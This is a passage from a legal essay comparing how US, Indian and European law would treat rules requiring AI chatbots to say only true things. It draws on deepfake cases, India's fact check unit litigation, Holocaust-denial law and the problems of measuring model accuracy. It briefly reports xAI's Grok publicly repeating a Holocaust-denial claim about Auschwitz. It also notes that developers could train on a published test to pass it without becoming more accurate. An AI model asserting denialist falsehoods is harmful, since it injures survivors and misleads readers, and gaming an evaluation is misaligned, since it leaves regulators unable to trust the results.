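Several American states have tried to stay within these limits while banning election deepfakes, which are realistic fake recordings of political candidates. The leading challenger to these bans is Christopher Kohls, a political satirist. On July 26, 2024, he posted a YouTube video in which an AI imitation of Vice President Kamala Harris said things she had never said. Kohls labelled it a parody, but Elon Musk shared it on X without saying so, according to Reason (2026).

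California passed two laws that September, and Kohls challenged both. The first, AB 2839, allowed lawsuits against people who distributed "materially deceptive" recordings of a candidate close to an election. It required a guilty state of mind, either knowledge or recklessness, and a recording reasonably likely to harm the candidate's reputation or electoral prospects. A federal judge still blocked most of the law in *Kohls v. Bonta* in October 2024, calling it "a hammer instead of a scalpel", and struck it down in August 2025.

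The first law failed partly because it targeted harm to a candidate's electoral prospects. Defamation law protects a person's reputation, whereas most campaign speech is meant to hurt an opponent's chances. The judge also thought that opponents and journalists could answer a fake video with accurate information. He rejected the second law, AB 2655, for a different reason. It required large platforms to remove or label such recordings, and a federal statute, Section 230, shields platforms from most liability for what their users post.

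Minnesota's 2023 law makes it a crime to share a deepfake near an election if the person knows it is a deepfake, or recklessly ignores the possibility, and intends to injure a candidate or influence the result. Kohls and Mary Franson, a state legislator who had shared Musk's post, challenged the law. In February 2026 the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Minnesota, refused to block it. The court held that Kohls had no standing because his parody label put the video outside the statute. Franson had waited 16 months after the law's passage to ask for an injunction, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026).

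Kohls and Franson then asked all 11 active judges of the court to rehear the case. According to MediaPost's *Political Commentator, Lawmaker Press Challenge To Minnesota's 'Deep Fake' Ban*, their lawyers argue that whether the statute applies depends only on how realistic a video is, and that the three judges invented an exception for labelled parody. Musk's company X has brought its own challenge, and the state has asked the judge to dismiss it, arguing that X has not shown a credible threat of prosecution (Law360's *Minn. AG Says X Lacks Standing To Challenge Deepfake Law*). Minnesota's law has survived so far, as Fortune (2026) reports, but the Eighth Circuit ruled on standing and delay and did not decide whether a state may punish this kind of falsehood.

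The Eighth Circuit's ruling in *281 Care Committee v. Arneson* (2014) will make the law harder to defend. The court struck down a Minnesota statute against deliberate or reckless falsehoods about ballot questions, largely because opponents could rebut them. The state can reply that a fabricated recording is different. A court can establish that Harris never spoke certain words more easily than it can decide whether a tax measure will close schools, and viewers may still believe the recording after reading a correction.

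A judge issued an injunction against Montana's deepfake law over viewpoint discrimination, according to *Montana Wanted to Stop AI Lies* (Manney, 2026), a September column on the conservative site PJ Media. According to the headline, the legislature was at fault for making criticism part of the offence. A law that punishes a fake video for making a candidate look corrupt, but permits one that makes her look heroic, cannot be justified as protecting voters from deception, because both videos deceive them.

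### What a developer can know about one output

Minnesota's law on fake nude images raises the state-of-mind question more directly. Since August 1, 2026, it has prohibited companies from letting users "nudify" people, which means altering or generating an image to show an intimate part of an identifiable person that the original did not show. The image must be "so realistic that a reasonable person would believe" the intimate part belongs to that person. The state can seek up to $500,000 each time a company allows this, as Kosseff (2026) explains in *Musk's Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI's First Amendment*. Musk's AI company xAI, whose Grok Imagine tool edits photographs, sued days before the law took effect.

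A law against nudified images is much easier to defend under *Alvarez* than a ban on false claims about vaccines, because a nudified image is a falsehood with an identifiable victim. One woman told legislators that she missed two months of work and went into debt after a man she knew made such images of her and dozens of others. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) cites a 2021 Eighth Circuit decision that upheld a ban on lying to gain entry to farms, because the lie was tied to a "legally cognizable harm". The same decision struck down a ban on lying to get a job at a farm, because that ban also covered lies that made no difference to the employer.

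The state also argues that the injury occurs when the program makes the image, even if only the person who requested it ever sees it. That argument works for a nude picture, since the woman it depicts loses privacy at that moment. It doesn't apply to a false statement about history, which injures no one in particular when a model writes it.

The weakest part of Minnesota's AI nudification ban is its treatment of fault. In MPR News' *First Amendment questions at center of lawsuit against Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026), First Amendment scholar Jeff Kosseff says a company is liable even if it didn't know about the image and tried to prevent it. The woman's consent makes no difference, and an "intimate part" includes the inner thigh. Kosseff considers xAI's arguments strong, but he expects Minnesota's law to be easier to defend than California's was because it is not aimed at political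 speech.

Minnesota replies that xAI cannot claim ignorance. Its brief lists the company's own figures for 2026: 50,000 suspended accounts, more than 70,000 reports to the national centre for missing and exploited children, and 244 arrests. These figures show that xAI knew people were abusing its tool, but also that it was trying to stop them. The statute imposes the same liability whether or not a company tries to prevent abuse.

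The best precedent for xAI on this point is *Smith v. California* (1959). Los Angeles had convicted a bookseller of stocking an obscene book without having to prove he knew its contents. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction, even though obscenity has no constitutional protection. A bookseller liable for every page will sell only the books he has read, so the public will lose lawful books too. A developer liable for every false sentence would have a similar reason to make its model refuse whole subjects.

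The comparison works better for false claims than for nude images. xAI concedes that it can disable nudification selectively, and doing so would block fairly little lawful speech. No developer can selectively disable false claims, because a model produces true and false sentences by the same process.

If courts do require a guilty state of mind, they will have to decide what it must be about. No employee reads an answer before the user receives it, so nobody at the company knows that it is false or has doubts about it. In defamation cases about public figures, recklessness means that the speaker actually had serious doubts about the statement. Applied literally, this test would almost never make developers liable.

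A developer can still know something about a kind of output. The clearest case is when it told the model what to say, as in the vitamin example. Another is when a developer learns from a complaint that its model keeps calling a named man a convicted thief and leaves the model unchanged. Test results are harder to judge. Every developer knows that its model gets some things wrong, and if that were enough to show recklessness, the standard would amount to strict liability. A sensible court would ask whether the developer knew of a specific and serious risk and ignored a practical way to reduce it.

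Even if researchers could show that a model's answer contradicted what the model internally represented as true, courts would still look for a guilty mind in a person. The contradiction would matter mainly as evidence of what the developer knew or had trained the model to do.

No court has yet decided these questions for Minnesota's law. The trial judge refused to block it because xAI had sued late and had not shown irreparable harm, as MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) reports. In October the Eighth Circuit suspended the law without explanation, but only while the appeal continues. Constantin's *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (2026) reports that the US Justice Department had already filed in support of the company. Kosseff thinks the appeal may settle what state of mind an AI company must have before a state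 can hold it liable.

### India's closed list

Indian law reaches a similar result more directly. Article 19(2) lists eight grounds for restricting speech, and falsity is not one of them. Neither is public health or the general public interest, so the vaccine rule would be hard to defend from the start.

In *Kaushal Kishor v. State of Uttar Pradesh* (2023), a five-judge bench of the Supreme Court held that the eight grounds are exhaustive and that the state cannot add to them by invoking another fundamental right, such as the right to life and dignity. The case followed a 2016 gang rape that a state minister had dismissed as a political conspiracy. The remark was offensive and, according to the victims' family, false. The family wanted the courts to restrain ministers from making such statements.

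Section 66A of the Information Technology Act made it an offence, among other things, to send a message online that the sender knew to be false in order to cause annoyance or inconvenience. In the earlier case of *Shreya Singhal v. Union of India* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down the whole section, including its ban on knowingly false messages. One of its reasons was that annoyance and inconvenience have no real connection with public order or any other ground listed in Article 19(2) of the Constitution.

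A government that wants to suppress a false claim must therefore identify a listed ground and show that the claim threatens it, and the connection must be close. In 1960 the Court rejected a law against urging people not to pay taxes because any resulting public disorder was too remote. In a 1989 film censorship case, it compared the necessary link to a spark in a powder keg. A rumour during a riot that one community is poisoning another's wells would easily meet that standard, but a false answer to one person's question about autism would not.

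India's criminal code punishes people who spread false information or rumours with intent to cause, for instance, the kind of public alarm that leads to offences against the state. It excuses anyone who had reasonable grounds to believe the information and spread it in good faith. Falsity is an element of the offence, but the danger to public order justifies the punishment.

The government also cannot justify a truth mandate as business regulation under Article 19(6), which allows limits on trade in the interests of the general public. In *Sakal Papers v. Union of India* (1962), a case about newspaper prices and page counts, the Supreme Court held that the state may not restrict speech under cover of regulating commerce. An appeal to the dangers of fake news also failed to persuade Patel (2024), the Bombay High Court judge who would have struck down the government's fact check unit in *Kunal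 Kamra v Union of India & Connected Matters*.

### False information before the Strasbourg court

The European Convention on Human Rights gives governments more room at this stage. A government can justify almost any truth mandate under one of the aims in Article 10(2), so its harder task is to show that the restriction was necessary.

In *Salov v. Ukraine* (2005), a lawyer named Salov had handed out a few copies of a forged newspaper during the 1999 presidential election. The newspaper reported that President Kuchma had died. A Ukrainian court gave Salov a five-year suspended sentence. The European Court of Human Rights found a violation of Article 10. It said the article does not prohibit people from passing on information even if they strongly suspect it is untrue. The Court took into account that Salov had not written the story, that he had doubts about it himself, and that very few people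 saw it.

*Brzeziński v. Poland* (2019) concerned a candidate in a local election whose booklet accused officials of mismanagement. Under a special procedure that requires a decision within 24 hours, Polish courts ordered him to stop distributing the booklet and apologise. The Strasbourg court accepted that states have good reason to counter false information during elections. But it found that the Polish judges had labelled his statements lies almost at once and left him to prove otherwise, although some were opinions with a factual basis.

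Two judgments against Russia in 2025 concern something closer to a truth mandate. After invading Ukraine in 2022, Russia made it a crime, punishable by up to 15 years in prison, to spread "knowingly false information" about its armed forces. Russian courts treated the Defence Ministry's account of the war as true and treated contradicting it as proof of lying. In *Novaya Gazeta v. Russia*, the Strasbourg court found that prosecuting journalists and other critics under this law and related ones violated Article 10. A rule requiring chatbots to treat a ministry's casualty figures as true would also assume that the official account is correct.

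In *Avagyan v. Russia*, the authorities had fined a woman for a 2020 Instagram comment doubting that her region had any real cases of COVID-19. Her comment was probably wrong, and protecting health in a pandemic is a strong aim. She still won at the European Court of Human Rights, because the Russian courts had not shown that she knew the claim was false or that her comment had done any harm. The court considers roughly the same two elements as American law but weighs them case by case, so a government with good evidence of both has a better chance there than in an American court.

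EU legislation also avoids banning statements merely because they are false. The Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms, requires the largest ones to assess and reduce risks to elections and public health, including risks from lawful posts. Mei and Sag (2025), in *The Illusion of Rights-Based AI Regulation*, argue that the EU's rules on AI invoke fundamental rights mainly to manage risk and keep institutions stable. If they are right, EU regulators are more likely to question how a company handles false output in general than to forbid a particular claim.

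### Why Holocaust denial is different

Germany, France and several other European countries make it a crime to deny the Holocaust, and the European courts have generally accepted these laws for reasons that depend much less on the falsity of the claim than one might expect. The laws look like they establish an official truth about history, which is what American judges fear most.

The German Constitutional Court's leading decision, from 1994, concerned a far-right party that had invited the British writer David Irving to speak in Munich. The authorities allowed the meeting on condition that the organisers prevented anyone from denying the persecution of the Jews, and the Court upheld the condition. It reasoned that a factual claim proven false contributes nothing to the formation of opinion, so freedom of expression does not cover it. German law departs from *Alvarez* on this point. But the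 Court also warned against demanding so much accuracy that people become afraid to speak.

The Court's second reason was dignity. The Nazi state had singled people out for murder because of their descent, and the Court accepted that respect for this history is part of the respect owed to Jews living in Germany, and that denying the history continues the discrimination. The Court held that the injury to them outweighed the speaker's freedom of expression, even if the denial formed part of a political opinion.

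German law has since kept the offence within limits. On the same day in 2018, the Constitutional Court let stand one conviction for denying the Holocaust and overturned another for playing down Nazi crimes. It overturned the second because the lower courts had not shown that the statements endangered public peace, and it was not enough that most people would find them repugnant.

The European Court of Human Rights explained the distinction most clearly in *Perinçek v. Switzerland* (2015). Switzerland had convicted a Turkish politician for calling the Armenian genocide "an international lie". The Court ruled, by ten votes to seven, that the conviction violated his freedom of expression. Without deciding whether the killings were a genocide, it found that he had not called for hatred and that there was no particular tension in Switzerland for his words to inflame. It added that punishing Holocaust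 denial is justified more because denial, in countries with experience of Nazi rule, always implies antisemitism and hostility to democracy, even when presented as research, than because the Holocaust is an established fact.

In *Pastörs v. Germany* (2019) the Court applied this view to a member of a German state parliament. The day after Holocaust Remembrance Day, he had told the chamber that people were exploiting "the so-called Holocaust" for political and commercial ends. The Court rejected his free speech complaint because he had deliberately used untruths to defame Jews and belittle their persecution.

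French law takes the same approach. In 2012 the Constitutional Council struck down an act that punished denial of any genocide recognised by French law, because parliament would be punishing people for disputing crimes that parliament itself had recognised. In 2016 the Council upheld the older ban on Holocaust denial, reasoning that denying those crimes is itself an incitement to racism and antisemitism and that a court had already established that the crimes took place.

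Supporters of the bans argue that denial publicly accuses survivors of inventing their suffering to gain sympathy or money. On this view, public debate is a poor remedy because each rebuttal treats the murder of someone's family as an open question, even though historians proved the facts long ago. A chatbot may add to the injury because it can repeat the denial, in the neutral tone of a reference book, to anyone who asks.

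Critics reply that a state allowed to punish one falsehood about history will go on to punish others. Russia has made it a crime to spread deliberate falsehoods about Soviet conduct in the Second World War, and officials there cite the same need to protect the memory of victims. Trials also give deniers an audience, and deniers can present a conviction as proof that the authorities have something to hide. In 2005 a group of prominent French historians, none of whom doubted the Holocaust, called for the repeal of laws that defined historical truth.

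The Russian example is a serious warning, but it counts more strongly against bans justified only by a claim's falsity than against bans justified by dignity and incitement. Claiming that Napoleon won at Waterloo is legal in Germany. German law restricts a false claim when it also attacks a group of living people, and a court can judge whether it does without accepting a ministry's version of events. A European government that relied on these cases to suppress a false claim about vaccines or inflation could point only to the claim's falsity.

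### Grok and Auschwitz

In November 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok, answering in French on X, wrote that the gas chambers at Auschwitz had served to disinfect against typhus, a standard claim of Holocaust deniers. A later post from Grok acknowledged that this was wrong. Paris prosecutors, who were already investigating X, added Holocaust denial to the case. In February 2026 they searched the company's Paris offices and summoned Musk and X's former chief executive, Linda Yaccarino, to voluntary interviews in April. The investigation was still preliminary and also covered sexual deepfakes and other suspected offences. The search does not show that prosecutors could prove any of them.

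The ban on Holocaust denial is the nearest European example of a law requiring a developer to make its model treat a claim as false. Prosecutors would first have to connect Grok's statement to a person or company. The courts convicted Pastörs for words he had chosen, but nobody at xAI appears to have written Grok's sentence. A system prompt that told the model to doubt accepted history would be strong evidence of intent. Without one, the company could say it made a mistake and corrected it.

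The French offence also applies only to public statements. Grok posted its answer on a social network where anyone could read it, so this case meets that condition, but an answer in a private chat might not. The ban does not require a model to assert anything. A developer can comply by having its model explain what happened at Auschwitz, set out the deniers' arguments and refute them, or decline to discuss the subject.

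## Whether the rule is clear enough to obey

A developer can tell fairly well what the French ban on Holocaust denial forbids, because the ban refers to particular crimes that a court has already established. Few truth mandates are so specific. A ban on "misleading" answers, or a duty to be "accurate", leaves the developer guessing which answers an official will object to. Courts in the United States, India and Europe can strike down a rule for vagueness alone, even when its aim is lawful.

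Unclear rules are a particular problem for AI developers. An editor unsure whether a sentence is legal can ask a lawyer and rewrite it, but a developer has to decide how its model will handle questions nobody has asked yet.

### Fair notice and official discretion

The US Supreme Court gave its standard account of vagueness in *Grayned v. City of Rockford* (1972). Richard Grayned had joined a demonstration outside an Illinois high school, and the city prosecuted him under an ordinance against noise that disturbs classes. The Court explained that people may break a vague law without knowing it, that police, judges and juries decide case by case what it forbids, and that people avoid any speech it might cover. The Court still upheld the ordinance, because a judge can measure the noise by its effect on a class in session. A law doesn't need mathematical precision, but it must give officials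 a standard other than their own opinion.

Courts expect more precision when a law restricts speech. *NAACP v. Button* (1963) arose after Virginia extended its ban on soliciting legal business to civil rights lawyers who encouraged Black residents to bring desegregation suits. The Court reasoned that the threat of enforcement can silence people almost as effectively as a prosecution, so a state may regulate speech only "with narrow specificity".

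Large companies with experienced lawyers can rely on the doctrine too. The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American broadcasting, had long tolerated isolated swear words and brief nudity on television. It tightened its policy in 2004, then found that Fox and ABC had violated the new policy in programmes they had aired before the change. In *FCC v. Fox* (2012), the Supreme Court set those findings aside because the broadcasters had not received fair notice. A regulator that added a claim to its list of falsehoods and then penalised a developer for answers its model had already given would lose for the same reason.

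The closest American ruling on an official standard of truth concerned doctors. In 2022 California made it professional misconduct to give a patient false information about COVID-19 that was "contradicted by contemporary scientific consensus". In *Høeg v. Newsom* (2023), a federal judge in Sacramento blocked enforcement of the law against the doctors who had sued. He found the law unclear about who had to agree before there was a consensus, and about how a doctor should keep up with a changing one. Another federal judge in California had refused to block the law a month earlier, and the legislature repealed it before an appeals court could settle the disagreement.

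A regulator could avoid most of these questions by naming a source, such as an agency's published vaccine schedule. But a clear rule can still be unconstitutional. For example, an order never to mention a particular massacre is easy to understand but would fail because it suppresses a named subject.

India's Supreme Court adopted much of the American reasoning in *Shreya Singhal*, the 2015 case that struck down Section 66A of the Information Technology Act. Police had used the section to arrest a young woman who complained on Facebook about the shutdown of Mumbai for a politician's funeral, and a friend who had liked her post. Section 66A covered "grossly offensive" messages and ones that caused annoyance or inconvenience. The Court pointed out that almost any opinion on a serious subject, such as the abolition of caste, will annoy somebody. British judges had also disagreed about whether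 the same message was grossly offensive or menacing, and the Court reasoned that if trained judges could not agree, the words were too vague for citizens and police to apply.

The leading European case on foreseeability is *Sunday Times v. United Kingdom* (1979). English courts had stopped the newspaper from publishing an article about thalidomide, a drug that caused birth defects, while families were still in dispute with the company that sold it. The European Court of Human Rights held that a law can be foreseeable even if people need legal advice to understand it. It found the English law of contempt clear enough but ruled against Britain because the ban was unnecessary. European judges may expect a large AI company to cope with some uncertainty because it can afford legal advice.

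A standard based on prevailing opinion is harder to defend. An English court ordered two people who had disrupted a fox hunt not to do anything that most of their fellow citizens would consider wrong. In *Hashman and Harrup v. United Kingdom* (1999), the European Court of Human Rights found that they could not know what this order prohibited. China's national standard, which explains accuracy partly as agreement with "mainstream perception", would have the same defect in Europe. Germany's Basic Law is stricter about crimes, requiring the legislature to define them before courts can punish anyone for them.

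### India's fact check unit

The fullest judicial argument about an official standard of truth comes from India. Central government rules already required online intermediaries, such as social networks, to make reasonable efforts to keep users from knowingly posting patently false information. On April 6, 2023, the government extended this duty to information about "any business of the Central Government" that its own fact check unit identified as "fake or false or misleading", but did not define any of those words.

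The rule worked by threatening a platform's safe harbour, which protects an online service from liability for what its users post if the service meets certain conditions. It contained no fine and no explicit power to order a deletion. But a service that failed to observe the rules would lose the protection and could face prosecution under any law that applied to the post. Justice Patel, one of the two Bombay High Court judges who first heard the challenge, reasoned that a platform loses almost nothing by removing one post and could lose its whole business by keeping it. He expected platforms to remove whatever the unit flagged. No platform had joined the challenge, which Kamra and associations of editors and magazines had brought as users.

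The government could not have put quite the same pressure on a chatbot's developer. The safe harbour protects companies that carry other people's words, so a developer whose own model writes the answer may not have that protection to lose. To get the same result, a government would have to attach another penalty, and it would still be hard to tell what "misleading" means.

The unit never began work under the rule. The government promised the High Court that it would not set up the unit yet, and extended that promise 11 times (Supreme Court of India, 2024). On January 31, 2024, the two High Court judges disagreed on every issue. In March the government appointed the fact-checkers of its Press Information Bureau, which handles official publicity, as the unit, and the Supreme Court suspended the appointment the next day.

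#### Patel's objections

The judges disagreed first about whether the rule covered honest mistakes. The older part applied only to people who "knowingly and intentionally" communicated falsehoods. Patel concluded that these words did not extend to the new part, because the new part followed the word "or" and created a separate category. Otherwise, it would add nothing to the old part. He also found that the government had contradicted itself, because its lawyers told the court that the rule required intent, but the Bureau's published definition of "fake" covered incorrect content "spread intentionally or unintentionally". The same definitions treated a partly true or selective presentation of facts as "misleading".

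Patel then asked how the unit would decide. Some statements, such as his example that the Thames runs through London, are plainly true. But the posts most likely to attract the unit's attention would question official figures on poverty, growth or COVID-19 deaths, or the government's account of a border clash. He imagined a newspaper reporting that a foreign study accuses an Indian company of manipulating its share price. If the government called this false, the newspaper would not know whether the government meant that no such study exists or that the accusation is wrong.

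India's law of evidence gave him another argument. It lets courts find a fact proved, disproved or, when the evidence doesn't settle the matter, "not proved". The rule made no provision for the third finding. The government's lawyers argued both that the rule's key words were impossible to define precisely and that they had mathematical precision. They supplied ten pages of dictionary definitions to support the second claim.

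The phrase "business of the Central Government" did not narrow the rule much. The government said the constitution and its own rules for allocating work defined the phrase. Patel found that the Bureau had already issued corrections on police matters, medicine, elections and remarks attributed to a Chief Justice. He thought these corrections also showed that the government had a milder remedy, since it could publish its own account and leave the original post online.

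#### Gokhale's defence

Justice Gokhale (2024), in *Kunal Kamra v Union of India & Connected matters*, would have upheld the rule. She read "knowingly and intentionally" as applying to all of it. On her reading, the rule would cover only someone who knew that a statement was false and still passed it off as true. It would not cover satire, opinion or criticism, including criticism of economic policy based on figures the critic believed but the government disputed.

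She also thought the unit had less power than Patel supposed. It could identify a post as false, but the platform would decide what to do, and attaching a disclaimer would count as a reasonable effort. A platform that lost its shield could still defend itself in court, where a judge would decide whether the post was false and whether the user had known. Under *Shreya Singhal*, a platform could lose the shield only over unlawful content that fell within the constitution's listed grounds for restricting speech, and Gokhale thought this limit applied to the new rule too.

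On vagueness, she relied on the ordinary meanings of the words, under which a "false" statement does not correspond to the truth and something "fake" does not exist. No one in the case had objected to the word "misleading" in the older part of the rule. She also considered the challenge premature because the unit's charter might supply definitions, and she saw no reason to presume that officials would act in bad faith.

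This defence is serious because legislatures have long used "misleading" in consumer and securities law, and courts manage to apply it. But those laws concern a buyer's or investor's decision, so a judge can ask whether the statement would have affected that decision. The Indian rule gave the unit no comparable test for a post on poverty or a border clash.

Gokhale's strongest point, the requirement of intent, would also have given platforms little guidance. She accepted that a platform cannot determine what a user knew or intended. A company that received a notice from the unit would therefore have to decide whether to keep the post without knowing whether the rule covered it. A court might vindicate the company years later, but the company would probably have removed the post by then.

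#### The tie-break and the appeal

On September 20, 2024, a third judge, Atul Chandurkar, agreed with Patel on every disputed point. In the Bombay High Court's *Kunal Kamra vs Union of India* (2024), he held that the government had to define the three words or at least explain how the unit would identify false information. Gokhale had treated the missing charter as a reason to wait, but Chandurkar held that the rule should be struck down because, without a charter, the decision was left to the unit's "unguided discretion".

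Chandurkar also refused to save the rule by narrowing it to "fake or false" information, because that would delete the word "misleading", which the government had chosen to include. The government's lawyer had promised that officials would leave satire and political comment alone, but Chandurkar followed *Shreya Singhal* in holding that one government's assurance doesn't bind the next.

The court formally struck the rule down on September 26, according to JSA's *Bombay High Court decision on fact-checking rule and its implications* (2024). Besides finding the rule vague, the majority held that the government could not judge claims about itself and that the rule went beyond the constitution's closed list of permitted restrictions. So better definitions alone would not have saved it. An article on Verfassungsblog (2024), a site about constitutional law, welcomed the result but argued that the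 court should have gone beyond the government's power to label information.

The government appealed. On March 10, 2026, three Supreme Court judges led by Chief Justice Surya Kant agreed to hear the case but refused to suspend the High Court's judgment in the meantime (Bawa, 2026, *'Important Issue' : Supreme Court Agrees To Hear Union's Challenge*). Kant sounded sympathetic to the government's aim, describing fake news as dangerous to institutions, including the army and the police, but he also called for clearly demarcated guidelines. According to the Supreme Court Observer's *SC issues notice in Union's appeal on IT Rules 2023*, one of the lawyers opposing the government again argued that nobody had defined "misleading". He added that newer rules had made the unit redundant.

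The Supreme Court has not yet decided the appeal, and for now the government cannot use the 2023 rule. The judges' remarks in March suggest that they might accept a more carefully defined version, although remarks at a first hearing are weak evidence of how a court will rule. In September 2026, the Bombay High Court indefinitely adjourned Kamra's separate case against the government's takedown portal (Benwal, 2026, *Bombay High Court Adjourns Sine Die Petition Filed By Kunal Kamra*).

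### Karnataka's bill

The state of Karnataka's 2025 draft bill on misinformation and fake news was considerably vaguer. Jawed (2025) reports in *Weaponizing Vagueness* that it covered content that was "misleading", "distorted" or "anti-feminist", along with disrespect for Indian culture and for symbols of Sanatan, a term for Hindu tradition. Offenders could have faced up to seven years in prison and a fine of a million rupees. An authority under the executive's control would have enforced the ban.

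The rule before the Bombay judges at least concerned claims of fact, but nobody can check against a record whether a model's answer disrespects a culture. A chatbot that explained feminist criticism of a religious text might violate one part of the bill, and one that defended the text might violate another. The bill did exempt satire and opinion from its separate offence of misinformation, which shows that its drafters could write more carefully. Jawed proposes civil remedies, supervised by an independent body, for content proved harmful. The bill was still before the state cabinet when she wrote in July 2025.

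### How the French Constitutional Council saved a false-news law

France's law of December 2018 against the manipulation of information lets a judge stop false claims from spreading online during the three months before a national election. A prosecutor, a candidate, a party or anyone else with an interest in the matter can apply, and the judge has 48 hours to decide. The law covers "inexact or misleading" factual claims that could distort the vote, so its wording is not much more precise than India's. Members of parliament asked the Constitutional Council to strike the law down.

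The Council upheld this part in decision 2018-773 DC, but only on a narrow reading. It ruled that the law covers only claims that can be objectively shown to be false, not opinions, parodies, partial inaccuracies or simple exaggerations. Both the falsity and the risk to the election must be manifest, meaning obvious. The claim must also be spread deliberately, on a massive scale and by artificial or automated means, such as a network of fake accounts.

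Chandurkar refused to narrow the Indian rule in this way. The difference is partly one of method. French judges routinely uphold a law on condition that it is given their interpretation, and that condition binds the courts and the authorities. An assurance from the Indian government's lawyer was not binding in that way. The French law also leaves the decision to a judge, while the Indian rule left the first decision to officials of the government that the claim was about.

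The first case under the law tested the narrow reading. On May 1, 2019, the interior minister, Christophe Castaner, tweeted that people had attacked the Pitié-Salpêtrière hospital in Paris and assaulted its staff. Videos soon showed demonstrators entering the grounds, apparently to escape tear gas. Two Communist politicians asked a Paris court to order the tweet removed before the European elections. The court refused because the tweet, though exaggerated, described a real event, and nobody had shown that it was spread by artificial means.

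The ruling makes the law fairly predictable but also shows how little it covers. The law did not cover a senior minister's seriously misleading account of a public event three weeks before a vote, so critics can reasonably question its purpose. But the "manifest" requirement gives a judge facing a 48-hour deadline a reason to refuse doubtful cases, and speakers can rely on that. A "misleading" standard would have encouraged the judge to decide which side had described the event more fairly.

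### Why a model's accuracy is harder to define

Each of these laws applies to a particular statement that someone can check against the evidence, but a duty of accuracy for an AI model covers every answer the model might give. The regulator therefore has to choose some questions to test the model on, decide what counts as a correct answer to each, and set an acceptable error rate, and each of these choices can change the result.

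Suppose a regulator puts 100 questions to two models. The first answers 60 correctly and 10 wrongly, and declines to answer the other 30. The second answers 70 correctly and 30 wrongly. If the regulator counts all the questions, the second model is more accurate, by 70 percent to 60. If the regulator counts only the questions each model tried to answer, the first is more accurate, by about 86 percent to 70. The harmonic mean of the two rates, a common compromise, is about 71 percent for the first model and 70 for the second. Under a law that required only "accuracy," neither developer would know which calculation mattered.

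Developers' own tests show how carefully questions must be selected to get agreement about correct answers. For SimpleQA, a 2024 set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI excluded any question without a single, stable answer and required two people to reach the same answer independently. When a third person answered a sample of 1,000 questions, the answers matched the agreed ones 94.4 percent of the time, and OpenAI estimated that about 3 percent of the questions were faulty. In 2025, Haas and colleagues at Google still found wrong answers, repeated questions and an uneven mix of topics in the set, and kept only 1,000 questions for their revised version, *SimpleQA Verified*.

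The problem gets worse with claims that people must judge against evidence. In *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025), Seo and colleagues compared 13 AI fact-checking systems on examples drawn from 14 fact-checking tests. They found that about 16 percent of the examples were ambiguous or mislabeled, and that these substantially affected the systems' rankings. A developer could fail a legal standard built on such a test because of the regulator's mistakes.

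Professional fact-checkers agree more often than their critics suggest, at least about clear cases. Lee and colleagues (2023) compared the American sites Snopes and PolitiFact and found 749 claims that both had checked. Once they allowed for small differences between the two rating scales, only one pair of verdicts conflicted. But the allowance matters, because a legal penalty might depend on the difference between "false" and "mostly false". Chloe Lim (2018) compared PolitiFact with the *Washington Post*'s fact-checker and found good agreement on outright falsehoods and obvious truths, but much less on statements in between. These studies support a narrow rule like the French one and count against penalising whatever an official considers misleading.

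Standards of political neutrality also require a choice about what to measure, because researchers use the term for different things. In November 2025 Anthropic published a test that gives a model 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing political positions and checks whether both receive equally good help. Scores ranged from 66 percent for Meta's Llama 4 to 97 percent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. AI graders from two companies agreed on more than 90 percent of individual cases, while human graders agreed on 85 percent. Automated grading may therefore be more consistent, but graders can agree and still share a mistaken idea of fairness.

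Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025) instead measured perceived slant, asking about 10,000 Americans to judge answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, both Republicans and Democrats saw nearly all the models as leaning left, though Republicans perceived a stronger slant. A developer could satisfy Anthropic's test and fail one based on public perception, or the reverse. The "truth-seeking" principle in American federal purchasing leaves some of the same choices open, but a buyer has more freedom to be vague than a regulator who imposes penalties.

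A government can make an accuracy standard clear by publishing its test, but developers could then train their models on the answers and pass without making the models more accurate in general. Keeping the questions secret prevents this but gives developers much less notice of what the rule requires. One compromise is to publish the subject, the sources of correct answers, the scoring method and some examples, and to keep the final questions secret. That could work for tax rates or drug doses, but not for "current affairs", because a list of approved sources would amount to a list of approved opinions.

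The EU's AI Act does not set a general standard of truth. It requires AI systems in listed high-risk uses, such as some hiring and credit decisions, to reach a level of accuracy appropriate to their purpose, and it requires developers to state that level and how they measured it. "Appropriate" is vague, but a system that sorts job applications has a definite task to judge it against, which a chatbot that answers questions on any subject lacks.

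### One claim under three rules

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether she can trust the government's employment statistics, and the chatbot replies that they overstate job growth. Its developer wants to know whether the law allows that answer.

If the Indian wording applied to chatbots, the answer would count as a statement about government business, because the central government runs the national labour survey. Whether the answer is false depends on what counts as a job. The survey treats unpaid work on a family farm or in a family shop as employment, and economists who exclude that work find slower job growth. Even if the answer is defensible, officials could call it misleading for not explaining why the survey uses the broader definition.

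A dispute over unemployment figures shows the risk. In January 2019 the *Business Standard* newspaper published figures from an unreleased official survey that put unemployment at 6.1 percent, the highest in decades. A senior official replied that the data were not final. The government released the same figure that May, after the general election. In January, a fact check unit could have labelled the newspaper's report misleading, along with any chatbot answer that repeated it. A cautious developer might guess that the unit would side with the government, but would be relying on knowledge of who runs the unit rather than on the text of the rule.

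A bare duty to be "truthful" gives no better guidance. In September 2025 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics estimated that its count of jobs for the previous March had been 911,000 too high. In August 2022 it had estimated that the count for that March was 462,000 too low. The chatbot's answer is right about one year and wrong about the other, and a regulator could choose either. "Truthful" can also mean either accurate or honest. A model trained on the original figures but not the revision would be honest but inaccurate in repeating them.

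The developer can rely on a clear answer only under the French wording. The chatbot's reply is a broad judgement about statistics. At worst it is partially inaccurate or exaggerated, and the Constitutional Council excluded both partial inaccuracies and exaggerations from the rule, so the developer doesn't need to work out who is right about job growth. The developer would have to worry if the reply had been that the statistics office never carried out its March survey, because the office could produce the completed forms and show that this was obviously false. Even then, a judge could act only if an election was near, the claim obviously threatened the vote, and someone was deliberately spreading it on a massive scale by artificial or automated means. One mistaken reply to one user would not meet those conditions, but an instruction to repeat the claim to millions of voters might.

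## Whether the rule stops speech before anyone hears it

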